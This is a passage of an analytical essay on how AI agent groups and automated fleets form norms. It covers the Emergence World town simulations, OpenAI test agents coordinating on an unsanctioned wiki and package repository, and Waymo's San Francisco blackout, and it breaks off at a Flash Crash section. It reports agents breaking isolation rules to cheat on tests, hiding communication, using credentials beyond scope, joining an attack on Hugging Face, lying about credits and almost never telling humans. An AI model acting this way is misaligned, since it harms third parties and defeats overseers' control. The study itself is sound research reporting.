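In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) set up five copies of the same town, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every agent in one town, and Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran another. The fifth town mixed all four models. Unlike Moltbook's agents, these had a built-in record of past events, a diary and notes on their relationships. They also died if they ran out of energy. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by winning votes for their achievements.

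The prompts called violence and theft crimes, and the arson tool's description called arson one too, but the program let agents commit all three. Other instructions encouraged violence. Agents could gain influence by punching one another, and one role called for "physical confrontations" to stir up productive conflict. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but the starting constitution and the prohibitions they reproduce don't mention it, and they later treat it as breaking no explicit rule. The rules therefore left a gap for the agents to fill.

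They could fill it as follows:

1. An agent submits a proposal at the town hall.
2. The others vote. Under the constitution, a proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it, so in a town of ten it needs the proposer and six others.
3. An administrator, which is a language model outside the population, carries out the result. It can amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent.

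In the Claude town, agents passed twelve measures on the first day, but the constitution made taking part in proposals a duty and silence a violation, and the prompt offered influence for getting proposals accepted. Flora, an agent instructed in its role description to push for taxes and make inaction expensive, proposed one of the first laws, an "Inaction Tax". The experiment therefore tests whether agents will use a procedure they have been told to use. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) also asked agents to write a constitution, and the drafts raised issues such as copying and self-modification. Neither experiment shows agents deciding on their own that they need laws.

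### How the five towns ended

Akkil and colleagues define four main outcomes:

- Stable deliberative governance: the agents keep using the town hall and add lasting rules, the population survives, and violations stay near zero.
- Collapse: fewer than half of the agents are still operating before the 15 days are over.
- Shared hallucination with sustained conflict: the agents all survive and talk constantly, but violations keep rising and they maintain elaborate stories that the town's records don't support.
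- Dysfunction without governance: the population survives with few violations, but agents don't vote or add substantive rules.

A fifth label, high-complexity mixed dynamics, covers towns that fit none of these.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions | Articles added to the constitution | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | Stable deliberative governance |
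| Gemini | 10 | 5.3 | 12 | Shared hallucination with sustained conflict |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | Collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Dysfunction without governance |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04 to 4.2, depending on the model | 15 | High-complexity mixed dynamics |

The researchers assigned these labels themselves, and two are questionable. The GPT-5-mini agents all died, so their town collapsed by the paper's own definitions. "Deliberative" is a generous label for the Claude agents, who cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as rubber-stamping.

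Giving agents a procedure was not enough to get them to use it. Agents in the Claude, Gemini and mixed towns used theirs throughout, while the Grok agents made a few proposals before they died. In the GPT-5-mini town, agents made proposals but nobody voted on them. This was probably part of a wider failure to act, since they also used few of the town's tools and explored little of it.

### Whether the laws changed conduct

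Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether agents obeyed the articles they passed, and the crime figures don't show whether they did. The Claude agents committed no crimes at any point, so there was no crime for their laws to reduce. The Gemini town added 12 articles while its crimes continued to rise at a nearly constant rate. In the mixed town, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten were dead by the end, so fewer were left to commit crimes.

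The researchers checked messages against credit records and confirmed 18 cases of deception in the Claude town, more than in any other town. In each case, an agent claimed to have no credits while holding some. The count overstates how often this happened, because an agent could send the same plea to several others. One of the town's first laws required public research claims to be testable, but it didn't cover pleas for money.

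The town's articles on falsifiability, which were intended to make claims more reliable, may even have encouraged some lying. Claude agents ran two declared experiments in which they spread false claims to see how the others would respond, and Akkil and colleagues say the articles rewarded this.

Passing a law also didn't guarantee that it would be carried out, unlike in GovSim, where a program carried out every law that passed. In the mixed town, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, and the survivors spent several days preparing to welcome it, but Lux never appeared. Agents could also misstate the law, as Flora did when it announced that an article was in force although the vote had failed.

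The other agents may have influenced conduct more than the laws did. Grok agents committed 0.4 violations per 100 actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6 in a town of only Grok agents. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. One agent, Kade, committed all three after another agent, Flora, burned down Kade's home twice. Kade retaliated by threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice.

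Akkil and colleagues call this dependence on the surrounding population "normative drift". They attribute the Grok agents' improvement to a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they say the Claude agents in the same town faced a "high-violation majority". The comparison is also based on three Grok agents and two Claude agents in a single reported run.

### How much one run can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" without saying how many. They report one representative run of each and say the overall pattern was consistent. If "several" means three, even perfect agreement would be weak evidence, because a town with only a 37% chance of ending a given way would still end that way in all three runs about one time in twenty. The differences between the models may be real, but the reported results don't establish how often a Claude town stays peaceful or a Grok town dies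 out. The researchers also used cheaper models, which may behave differently from the same companies' best ones.

The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, and they argue in their paper that the field needs tests of this kind. They have released the prompts and logs, so others can check the results. Some figures need checking, since Flora's arsons in the mixed town number 28 in a table in the paper but 56 in the narrative.

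Moltbook is also a single run. It has far more agents, but it has no comparison site and no reliable way to tell which actions people directed. To test self-government directly, researchers would need to run the same town many times, with and without a town hall, and remove the duty to vote from the prompts. They could then see whether agents ask for a procedure when they lack one, and whether conduct changes after a law passes.

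## How OpenAI's agents made norms on unsanctioned message boards

Moltbook's agents could talk to each other but had no task that required them to work together. In two incidents in 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on test tasks shared the goal of scoring well. OpenAI meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, but they found shared places to write and used them to help each other cheat.

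One group of agents wrote on a German-language programming wiki that had received about twenty edits in the previous ten years. Each agent had to answer five or six timed questions in a row, and agents that were ahead posted questions and answers for those behind. The group made most of its roughly 15,000 edits between late May and late June. The other group used an internal package repository, a store from which programs download software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

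### The rule that existed and the rule that was missing

OpenAI designed the tests for agents working alone, and the wiki agents had permission only to read the web. Making contact with each other therefore broke an existing rule. At least one agent seems to have understood this, since it called the repository board a "covert mailbox".

Once the agents were in contact, they shared a message board that nobody administered. They had no rules for how to identify themselves, who could change a shared file or how long to wait for objections. OpenAI had little reason to write such rules for a place where its agents weren't supposed to be. A default rule could have covered the situation by requiring any agent that found messages from other agents to stop and tell a person. But the agents had already ignored one rule to reach the board, so they might have ignored this one too.

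### What is known about the two boards

Four independent researchers published the wiki's edit history in September. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) and *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) both analyse it, but neither study had access to the agents' instructions, private reasoning or test results. The history contains about 3,100 usernames, but many belonged to agents that weren't taking the test, and an agent could use more than one name. Lütje estimates that there were about 880 test runs, or between 800 and 1,400 under other assumptions. The wiki was only one of several meeting places. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites, and one of the original researchers told Fortune (2026) that agents had been active before and after the period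 covered by the first report.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main source on the repository. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed them to quote only thirty raw snippets of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism from Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

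The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. These assistants made mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues warn that the assistants may also have made the agents under investigation look better coordinated than they were. The message counts, which come mostly from text searches, are probably more reliable than the stories about individual agents.

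### How names and formats spread on the wiki

A newcomer to the wiki had to choose a page, a username and wording for its message. De Marzo and colleagues found that a simple copying rule predicts all three choices. The wiki had no index, so newcomers relied on a list of recent edits. A page that made up a fifth of the last 100 entries received about a fifth of the choices. The number of agents that had already written on the page mattered much less.

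Usernames such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08" were made up of capitalised pieces. The 1,201 usernames of agents taking the test contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. The researchers simulated agents that built names from three pieces, copying each piece from one of the last thirty names 93% of the time and inventing a new one the rest of the time. The simulation produced 252 different pieces.

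Agents also had to choose between competing terms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. Let *ρ* be the share of uses on a page that are "R4". The chance that a newcomer writes "R4" is then

*P* = *μ*₁ + (1 − *μ*₁ − *μ*₂)*ρ*,

where *μ*₁ is the chance of writing "R4" on a page that contains only "#4", and *μ*₂ is the chance of the reverse. The first is about 5%. If the second is 4%, a page on which 58% of uses are "R4" will lead 58% of newcomers to write "R4", so the lead doesn't grow. In the naming game, by contrast, agents that followed the majority of five partners turned a 58% share into 65%.

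Without that kind of growth, early writers mattered more. If the first agent on a page wrote "R4", the next one did so 96% of the time. As a result, most pages were internally consistent but differed from one another. When the majority on a page conflicted with recent use across the wiki, agents followed the page 72% of the time. An outsider could therefore set a page's convention by writing on it first.

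Lütje found that the agents' report formats converged within a day, but four proposed naming schemes failed within hours. The format that succeeded combined four items that every agent had in its prompt, which made it a focal point.

### How agents addressed each other in the repository

The repository board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most took their names from their tasks, and they soon shared a message format. A message started with "zz", followed by a word for its type, such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER or URGENT, and the sender's name. It often ended with the label a reply should use.

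The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the "zz" put these messages at the top. Nobody had to enforce the convention, because an agent that left out the "zz" only made its own message harder to find.

Mailboxes, which were places for messages to one particular agent, took longer to catch on:

1. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox and announced it on the board. Nobody ever used it.
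2. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It noted that this was "not the existing convention".
3. Minutes later, it wanted to write to another agent, found that this agent had no mailbox, and went back to the main list.
4. After about five more hours, the other agent left a message in the new mailbox and later created one of its own.
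5. That same day, another agent looked at a third mailbox seven minutes after its creation and copied the idea. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

Two agents invented the mailbox separately, but it was useful only once other agents also checked and wrote to mailboxes. By 13 July, about 19,500 messages involved mailboxes.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

Agents also had to avoid overwriting each other's work. They named an "owner" for a shared file or job, posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and used VETO or STOP to block an action. These conventions are harder to maintain than "zz", because an agent in a hurry can gain by ignoring a HOLD.

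Wijk and colleagues describe a team that had agreed that only member B would write a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B stopped responding. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the single-writer rule. It looked for a precedent and found that a third agent, C, had once made an emergency replacement after waiting for a while. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

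B's ownership worked like a residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the rules don't cover. The team had no rule for what to do if an owner disappeared, so D did what C had done, and B's approval made others more likely to do the same. People develop rules from precedent in much the same way.

Under the veto convention, agents treated silence as consent, but they had not agreed on how long a proposer must wait for objections. One agent made a high-stakes proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead when no one objected. Its peers had little chance to read the proposal or object to it.

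HOLD sometimes failed. One agent discovered that someone had changed shared files despite its HOLD. It suspected a "reckless or malign" peer (the investigators' paraphrase) and decided to reverse the change and post a VETO. Another noted that many agents were violating a hold but decided to respect it anyway. These reactions suggest that some agents thought others ought to obey a HOLD, which is part of what makes a norm. The examples don't show how often agents complied or whether those that broke a HOLD faced consequences.

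### Signatures after a case of mistaken identity

Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. An agent called CDA23 then announced that future instructions to go ahead would need a signature.

CDA23 published a public key, a string that others can use to check whether a message came from the holder of the matching secret key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one acted on a signed instruction without doing so. A valid signature showed that two messages came from the same key holder, but not who that holder was or whether it had the right to give instructions.

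CDA23 was itself an important coordinator that day. The investigators believe it introduced signing largely so that agents could prove who was issuing a HOLD, VETO or go-ahead. The scheme therefore helped the agents that gave orders as well as those that received them.

### How a coordinator emerged

The best-known coordinator arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could work longer. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace a part that OpenAI redacted). The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] saw that agents were duplicating each other's work and began sending them assignments, eventually hundreds.

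No one elected or appointed PHASEONE[big], unlike the leaders in Faulkner's simulated fishery. It didn't control the board either, sending an average of about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from an estimated 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Its influence was wider than these figures suggest, because agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

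PHASEONE[big] could not make anyone obey, but agents put pressure on each other. One had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to delay. A peer urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that fairness required it to run the experiment, and it apparently did. Agents may also have mistaken requests for instructions from someone with the authority to give them. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings.

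### The agents that objected

Objections were rare and seldom changed the outcome. One agent judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided an action that could have disrupted the company's servers but kept taking part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

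A veto did stop one action. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the others for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the plan. The objector's name, 38148C, differs only by its capital letter from that of the agent whose discovery had set off the attack. If they were the same agent, it objected to manipulating a person by email while it was helping to break into a company.

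Refusing to take part removed one worker among hundreds from the group, and a veto worked only if another agent was willing to wait for it. Telling a person could have ended the episode, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and none told anyone. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. Others raised the problem on the board, treating the group as the proper authority.

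### Comparing the agents with a crowd in a disaster

Tomer Simon of Microsoft Security spent years studying how people communicate in emergencies. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, he compares the two incidents with disasters in which people lose their usual means of communication, gather on whatever channel still works and improvise rules for using it.

The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian explained such improvisation in *Collective Behavior* (1957) with what became known as emergent norm theory. When an event leaves people without familiar rules, they look to each other for cues. A few propose what to do, and the crowd comes to see some of these proposals as proper conduct. Some people remain unconvinced but may go along because they think the others agree.

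In one of Simon's human examples, the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, people on Twitter used competing hashtags until responders coordinated and one hashtag prevailed. The repository agents settled on shared formats in a similar way, and some took risks for strangers, as people do in disasters. The comparison fits the wiki less well, because no division of roles or self-sacrifice is documented there. The two incidents also aren't independent evidence, because both involved OpenAI's agents.

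Simon suggests from this comparison that agents develop a working society when they share a pressing task, which Moltbook's agents lacked. He accepts that such a task isn't sufficient. In Silo-Bench, a test in which agents must combine information that each holds separately, groups of fifty or more failed all the hardest tasks.

Agents don't seem to need the kind of pressure found in a disaster to form norms either. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), researchers gave teams of agents a forum they were allowed to use. Although these agents hadn't lost a communication channel, they adopted habits for coordinating and invented most of their most common message tags without being told to. The threshold for counting a habit was low, at three posts by at least two agents. A single agent rarely took the lead, possibly because the teams were much smaller than the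 repository group.

### A simpler explanation

Shared training and similar tasks could account for much of the same behaviour. About 95% of the repository agents were copies of one model, and all of them probably had tasks from the same test. That would explain why two of them invented the mailbox separately. HOLD, owners and signatures also resemble the common programming practices of locking files, assigning owners and signing changes, and the models' training data includes a great deal about these practices.

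OpenAI suggested that its models tend to open unauthorised channels because they generalised from being trained to work with other agents. The agents had also used unsanctioned boards during training since May, though the training may not have rewarded this.

Copying explains how agents chose among conventions, but it is hard to distinguish from the effects of shared training. Lütje looked at wiki newcomers whose first page contained no coordination markers, which were standard labels in the agents' reports. Of the newcomers who later used a marker, 40.2% had earlier requested other pages that contained one, compared with 31.7% of the newcomers who did not later use a marker. He first took this as a sign that markers had spread from agent to agent, but later withdrew the claim, partly because agents with similar habits may choose both the same pages and the same labels. The choice between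 "R4" and "#4" is better evidence of copying, because agents wrote whichever form was on the page, and a fixed preference from training would have produced the same form everywhere.

Simon agrees that the agents learned the components of their behaviour from human text, and he doesn't claim that they inherited a script for disasters. An explanation based on training is compatible with a description of the group. But if training, similar tasks and copying already explain the conventions, the disaster comparison explains little more. It is more useful for raising questions about the group.

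### Coordination, truth and authorisation

Simon separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether its actions are authorised.

The evidence that coordination helped the agents is mixed. For the wiki, Lütje compared 510 reconstructed groups of agents that had the same questions and found no robust link between coordination and documented progress through the test. He couldn't measure whether their answers were correct. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents in the repository reached milestones that none would have reached alone. But those agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and the investigators can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

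On the second question, the repository agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The test's published description had led them to expect this check, but OpenAI didn't use it. Because they expected the check, the agents didn't rely on answers they had worked out within hours and that would have passed. Much of their later work was an attempt to get around the check.

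Hundreds of agents repeated this belief, but it came from a single document, so the repetition added no evidence. Signatures couldn't help because they confirm who made a claim, not whether it is true. The agents did better when they could test a claim for themselves. When one suggested that running out of memory was making their machines restart, others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. This fits Simon's view that a crowd's ability to correct itself depends partly on whether its members can check what they hear.

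The answer to the third question is no in both incidents. The wiki agents wrote about their own termination in 537 edits, but Lütje found none that discussed whether their actions were permitted. The repository agents often discussed permission, but mostly permission from each other. One that had obtained login details for an outside service noted that no HOLD applied and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The agents could agree on who wrote to their own shared files, but they had no right to give each other access to someone else's systems.

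The people who did have authority bore much of the burden. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out of its systems, and the wiki's moderator had thousands of pages to delete. When the deletions began, agents made backup pages and carried on. Nolan reports that activity on the wiki stopped abruptly only after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers who uncovered the incident took this as a sign that the company had stepped in.

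## What Waymo's robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road and waited. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. None of the OpenAI agents told a person what was going on, but the robotaxis, according to Waymo, sent requests for help faster than its staff could answer them.

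### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The power began to fail at 1:09 pm on a Saturday, after a fire at a PG&E substation. The outage peaked about two hours later, when around 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and police directed traffic at some intersections. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) described cars freezing mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing.

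Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article based on the mayor's text messages, gives the times of what followed:

- At 4 pm, Waymo told the Chronicle that it was still serving the city.
- At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire.
- At 6 pm, Waymo suspended its service.
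- At 8:24 pm, after a phone call with Lurie, Mawakana texted him that all the locations he had reported were clear. She said they had been clear since before 7 pm and apologised that nobody had told him.

Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow truck operators told reporters they spent hours removing other Waymo cars. Most of the utility's customers had power again by midday on Sunday, and Waymo resumed service that afternoon.

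At a later City Hall hearing, officials discussed 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, some of which allegedly blocked emergency vehicles. The delays affected passengers, other drivers and emergency crews, none of whom had a say in how the cars behaved.

### A rule for each car and none for the queue

Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first. Waymo programmed its cars to do the same, and says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the blackout, that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car that was unsure could also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The staff advise the car but don't drive it, and it usually then moves on.

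Waymo says its cars make these requests for confirmation only occasionally, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

This procedure set out when a car should send a request to staff. Waymo has not described any rule for how long a car should wait, which car the staff should answer first, or what the cars should do if the staff fell behind. The fleet apparently had no rule for the case in which many cars sent requests at once. Waymo could order every car off the road, and it did so nearly five hours after the lights began to fail.

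Coordination is easy in the corridor example when one owner runs every robot. Waymo ran all these cars and could have programmed them to coordinate, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company may have treated each car as independent. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting.

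Smith also criticises the engineering standard for automated driving. A car that can't complete its trip is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", and he has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, pausing in a live lane, where a human driver would not, shouldn't be enough.

The cause of the long waits is still partly unclear. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that mobile networks failed and the cars lost contact with their base. In its post, Waymo attributes the waits to the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. At the hearing, the company said that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, and that the blackout had overwhelmed the system.

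If most of the 7,000 crossings took place between 1:09 and 6 pm, the cars crossed about 24 dark signals a minute. Seventy people could have answered a question at every crossing if each answer took less than three minutes, and the cars supposedly sent requests at only some of them. Any long waits may therefore have had another cause: the requests may have come in bursts, the staff may have been busy with other cities, or the answers may have been slow or failed to get through. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long they took to answer, which would help identify the cause.

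### Why the queue grows with the fleet

A rule that is sensible for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 cars are on the road. Each moving car meets a dark signal every 4 minutes and asks staff for confirmation at one signal in five, so it asks once every 20 minutes. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute.

At first all 600 cars are moving and send 30 requests a minute, 10 more than the staff can answer, so the queue grows. A waiting car sends no new requests, so requests arrive more slowly as the queue gets longer. With *W* cars waiting, the others send (600 − *W*)/20 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when this equals 20, at *W* = 200. The last car in the queue then waits 200/20 = 10 minutes. The queue reaches 126 cars after 20 minutes and 190 after an hour.

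At that point 400 cars are moving, and this number depends only on the staff and on how often a car sends a request. Doubling the fleet to 1,200 would still leave only 400 cars moving, while the other 800 would each wait 40 minutes.

The table compares three remedies. Each entry gives the number of cars waiting once the queue has settled and how long each one waits.

| Remedy | 600 cars | 1,200 cars |
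|---|---|---|
| None | 200 cars, 10 minutes | 800 cars, 40 minutes |
| More staff: 30 answers a minute | No lasting queue | 600 cars, 20 minutes |
| Fewer requests: ask at one signal in ten | No lasting queue | 400 cars, 20 minutes |
| Fleet-wide default: proceed after one minute without an answer | 29 cars, 1 minute | 57 cars, 1 minute |

Either adding staff or reducing requests clears the queue for 600 cars, but neither is enough once the fleet doubles. Extra staff would also have little to do on most days. The default limits the wait for a fleet of any size, but more cars cross without confirmation, about 30% of those that ask in the smaller fleet and 65% in the larger one.

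Whether that is acceptable depends on why the car sent the request. If it only needed to confirm that the signal was dark because of the power cut, one answer would do for the whole fleet. But if a police officer is directing traffic at the intersection, a car that applies the four-way-stop rule may drive when the officer wants it to stop. A bad default would also lead every car to make the same mistake. Pulling over after a minute would be more cautious, although a car stuck in gridlock may have no room to do so.

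The example leaves out stopped cars blocking others, and that blocking would make the queue worse. The cars in the example also cross 100 dark signals a minute once the queue settles, about four times the rough average for the real fleet, so the example can't be used to estimate actual waits.

### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted

Waymo's main remedy was an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark signals "more decisively". The cars will probably send fewer requests and default more firmly to treating dark signals as four-way stops. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. It didn't say whether it now limits how long a car waits for an answer.

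William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars could have handled the blackout if Waymo had let them act without confirmation from remote staff. He partly blames regulators for requiring a connection to those staff. The 7,000 crossings give his argument some support, but they don't show what would have happened at the intersections where cars stopped to request confirmation.

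Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, draws nearly the opposite lesson. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon expert on autonomous vehicle safety, also want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. The invented queue supports that idea, because a staffing level that works for 600 cars can fail badly for 1,200.

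Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" and worries most about an earthquake, which could cut power, block roads and disable mobile networks at once. He wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. The law professor Matthew Wansley had proposed mandatory simulations in a paper two months before the blackout, and a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning in late 2024. An update for power cuts may not help much in other emergencies. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in flooded San Francisco streets, according to a local report cited in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

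### Who may give orders to a driverless fleet

On the night of the blackout, Lurie asked Waymo to get its cars off the road, and the company complied. Waymo told reporters that it had coordinated closely with the city throughout. But at the hearing, its project manager Sam Cooper acknowledged that the Department of Emergency Management and other agencies had struggled to reach the company. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed people in this field and among the least empowered.

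California had already begun to fill this gap. In 2024, legislators passed Assembly Bill 1777, which lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, but companies didn't have to comply with its emergency provisions until July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, was still writing the detailed rules. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV first published them for comment in April 2025 and closed a second round of comments two days before the blackout. The blackout didn't prompt the rules, though it may have influenced the final version.

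The DMV announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The full text is in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 1 July 2026, it has given emergency officials several ways to direct the cars:

- An official can send an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area for as long as the official specifies.
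- The company must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and an official standing near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a device on the car.
- Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.
- If a car has an override system, it must let police and firefighters immobilise or move the car themselves.

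Under these rules, an emergency official would no longer need the mayor to text a chief executive about a blocked fire truck. But the two-minute limit applies to the company's order to the cars, and the cars may take much longer to leave. In a blackout, they would also have to cross intersections with dark signals to leave, which could lead to more requests for confirmation.

Article 3.8 sets no deadline for answering a car's own request, and the 30-second limit applies only to calls from officials. State senator Dave Cortese has introduced Senate Bill 1246, which would more directly address the cause of the December backlog. It would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor at a time, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

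### Citing a car with no driver

Police also had no way to issue an ordinary ticket to a driverless car. In 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to cite. State law required them to issue a moving violation to a licensed person, as a DMV spokesman explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

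Since July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead:

1. The officer records the alleged violation, the time, the place and the licence plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration documents or hands it to a company representative. Otherwise, the officer sends copies to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.
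3. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it as a priority because the car seemed dangerous.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and can demand video and sensor data.

A notice under Article 3.8 carries no fine. The DMV's stronger sanction is its power to suspend or revoke a company's permit, or to restrict the number of cars, where and when they operate, and the types of road they use. This makes more sense than a ticket for each violation when a company's software drives every car, because the company can correct the same fault across the whole fleet. Companies must also report every quarter on cars that became immobilised, which should let regulators see whether small stoppages are becoming more common before another large one.

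### The first months under the new rules

On the Fourth of July, three days after the emergency rules took effect, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco, where more than 100,000 people had come for the fireworks. Some of the cars stalled or ran out of battery. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, citing reports that the manual overrides had not worked as designed. He asked for overrides that work, more openness from companies before and after major events, and proof that their systems can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

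Geofencing may not have been ready by then. A company has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages, so even if the city had applied on 1 July, Waymo would have had until mid-August. On 28 July, Congressman Kevin Mullin, joined by Lurie, proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

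On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways but letting them continue on other streets. It called the cars an "imminent hazard". Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

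## How exchanges decided which Flash Crash trades to cancel

Like Waymo's cars, many trading programs stopped on 6 May 2010 when they could not determine what to do. US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes that afternoon and then recovered, in what is now called the Flash Crash. With many buyers gone, some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges had the power to cancel such trades, but they had no rule for setting a cutoff when prices broke down in hundreds of securities at once, so they chose one after the market closed.

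### How trading programs pushed prices down

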